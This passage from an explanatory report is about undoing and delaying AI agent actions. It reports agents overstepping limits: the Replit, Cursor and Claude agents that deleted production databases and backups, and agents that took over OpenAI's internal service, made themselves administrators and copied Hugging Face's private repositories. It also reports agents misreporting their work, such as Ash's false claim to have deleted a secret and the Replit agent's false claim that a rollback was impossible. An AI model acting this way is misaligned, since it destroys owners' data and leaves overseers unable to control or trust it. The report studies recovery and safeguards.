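The bracket order led to only two further actions by agents. Suppose instead that every new action prompts two more an hour later. After three hours there are 15 actions, counting the first (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). After six hours there are 127, and after twelve there are 8,191.

If staff need ten minutes to undo each action, 15 actions take two and a half hours and 127 take about 21 hours. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work falls from 86% for 15 actions to 28% for 127. Staff must also stop the agents before undoing anything, because the agents would take 128 new actions in the seventh hour.

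In practice, the number of actions seldom doubles so steadily, and many actions prompt no others. The harder problem may be finding the actions that matter. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) records which of a team's steps depend on which, so when one fails, the system can trace and undo only the later steps that relied on it. This works inside one system that logs everything, but A's owner would have no such record of what B and C did.

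### Deleted databases and a secret that survived

*Agents of Chaos* describes a case with both a needless loss and a failed deletion. A researcher got Ash, an agent she didn't own, to promise to keep a made-up password secret, then asked it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she persisted, it offered the "nuclear" option of resetting the email account on its own machine, and did so after she approved twice.

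The reset cut Ash off from its email, and its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server. The next day Ash published a long account of the incident on Moltbook, which drew more attention to the secret.

An agent can also wrongly report that its action can't be undone. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database used by investor Jason Lemkin's application during a freeze on changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. Owners should therefore check for themselves whether a deletion succeeded and whether the data can be recovered.

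In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental firms. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and caused 30 hours of chaos. Backups offer little protection against an agent that can delete them. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the agent had been working on a test version of the system, but its access key had such broad powers that it deleted the backups too.

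The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's data, but Tom's Hardware reports that it then did, apparently in full. PocketOS was fortunate that Railway could still find the data.

Others recovered less. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Such reports are weak evidence of how often agents delete databases, because agents' routine work doesn't make the news.

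### A correction that made things worse

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost money through conventional software, but its attempt to fix the problem is a useful warning for owners of agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order.

On 1 August 2012, Knight started using new software on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician had failed to install it on one of the eight servers, which still held a trading function that Knight no longer used. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on that function. When orders with this marker reached the eighth server, the old function started sending out orders of its own. It could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it had no working way to stop itself.

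While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old function and were still receiving orders with the marker, so they began to misfire too. The staff had restored the software to an earlier state but not the orders it received, which is the mismatch Randell described.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it hadn't meant to sell. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved. Knight had to offset its trades in the other 148 with new ones, and lost more than $460 million altogether.

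Although returning to the last working version is often sensible, Knight's staff would have done better to disconnect all eight servers first, so that no new trades were made while people found out which version was safe.

### Cleaning up after July 2026

OpenAI cleaned up twice after its agents took over the internal service they downloaded software from. Early in July, staff kept a copy of the service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents soon set up a new message board.

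The second clean-up began after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six workloads and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also wiped the machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Eventually they removed the download service from that environment.

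On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used them to make themselves administrators again. They did not need any program from the first attack to still be running. A clean-up therefore has to cover what agents wrote down as well as any programs they left running.

Shutting down the research model took several attempts too. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that every workload on that family of models was stopped and the models were locked away. But staff found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

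Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and recommended that users replace their own access tokens. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* relays a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the company had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from the hacking test across the company's systems. Staff struggled to tell this code from real malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they weren't sure about.

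*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. Hugging Face therefore had much less to restore than to secure.

Neither company could undo the disclosures. Replacing a stolen password compensates for its theft by making the stolen copy useless. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and copied source code can't be made useless in the same way. OpenAI could delete its copies, but Hugging Face would have to trust that no others existed.

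### Systems that let agents undo their work

Developers have begun to build undo functions into the software that runs agents. *GoEX* (2024), an early design, lets people judge an action by its result instead of approving it beforehand, and undo it if they don't want it. Where a service offers no undo, the software prepares one itself, for example by copying an email before deleting it. For actions it can't undo, the design relies on limiting the possible damage in advance.

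STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), it divides each repair into short stretches and keeps a list of the actions taken. It uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the changes, and an undo agent reverses those it rejects. Being able to reverse a failed repair lets the agents safely try another. Its developers report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier systems in two sets of tests, though that result is for the whole system, not the undo agent alone.

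These tests suit an undo system well, because the agents have administrative control over the service they are repairing and no customer has acted on the changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, a system that also deals with outside services. It saves a copy of what the agent controls and records a compensating action for each remote change. To undo the work, it restores the copy and runs the compensating actions. This works only if those actions exist and succeed, and a refund request can fail as easily as a payment can.

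*POLAR* takes the opposite approach. Its software tries to work out how to reverse an action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if it isn't reversible enough. This is more cautious, but a system that rejected every irreversible action couldn't send an ordinary email.

Undo functions are rare in research on agents with persistent memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 include systems that correct an agent's own memory, and fewer can reverse a payment or deletion outside the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents' actions are mixed, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordinating with the other agents, which current systems don't handle well.

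Reversing actions between agents with different owners would require agreements as well as software. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes building on existing arrangements, such as banks' power to void fraudulent payments. It warns that owners might then monitor their agents less carefully, because the rollback service's operator would bear the cost of the agents' mistakes. Charging owners for each reversal would reduce this risk, but a high charge might make them slow to report mistakes.

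### Waiting before an action takes effect

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. Railway already held some deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, and it extended the delay to more kinds of deletion after the PocketOS incident. The agent's command appears to work immediately, but the provider can still cancel it during the delay.

How long to wait depends on how quickly somebody would notice a mistake and on what the delay costs. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake that does $5,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $5 per action. If people are equally likely to notice a mistake in any hour, and take 12 hours on average, a delay has these effects:

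| Delay | Mistakes caught in time | Damage prevented per action | Net benefit if each hour costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63% | $3.16 | $1.96 |
| 24 hours | 86% | $4.32 | $1.92 |
| 48 hours | 98% | $4.91 | $0.11 |

Delaying a deletion usually costs much less per hour, because the owner pays only for storage, so a delay of 48 hours or longer makes sense unless the data is personal and someone has a right to have it erased quickly. For a train ticket or an urgent repair, even an hour's delay may do more harm than good. A delay achieves nothing unless a person or program checks the waiting actions. In the bracket example, an hour's delay on A's order would help only if A's owner, or a program that compares new orders with the usual ones, checked it within the hour.

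Requiring a person's approval instead would often interrupt agents. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded, attack-free runs under a rule that requires approval for anything an agent can't exactly restore, and for some actions that might leak data. The rule would have required approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

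Delays also add up when agents depend on one another. If ten agents in a supply chain each hold their orders for an hour, the last one starts nine hours late. Owners could avoid most of this delay by holding only large or unusual orders. They could also show held orders to the next agent, marked as provisional, so that it could check the price of steel but not yet buy any.
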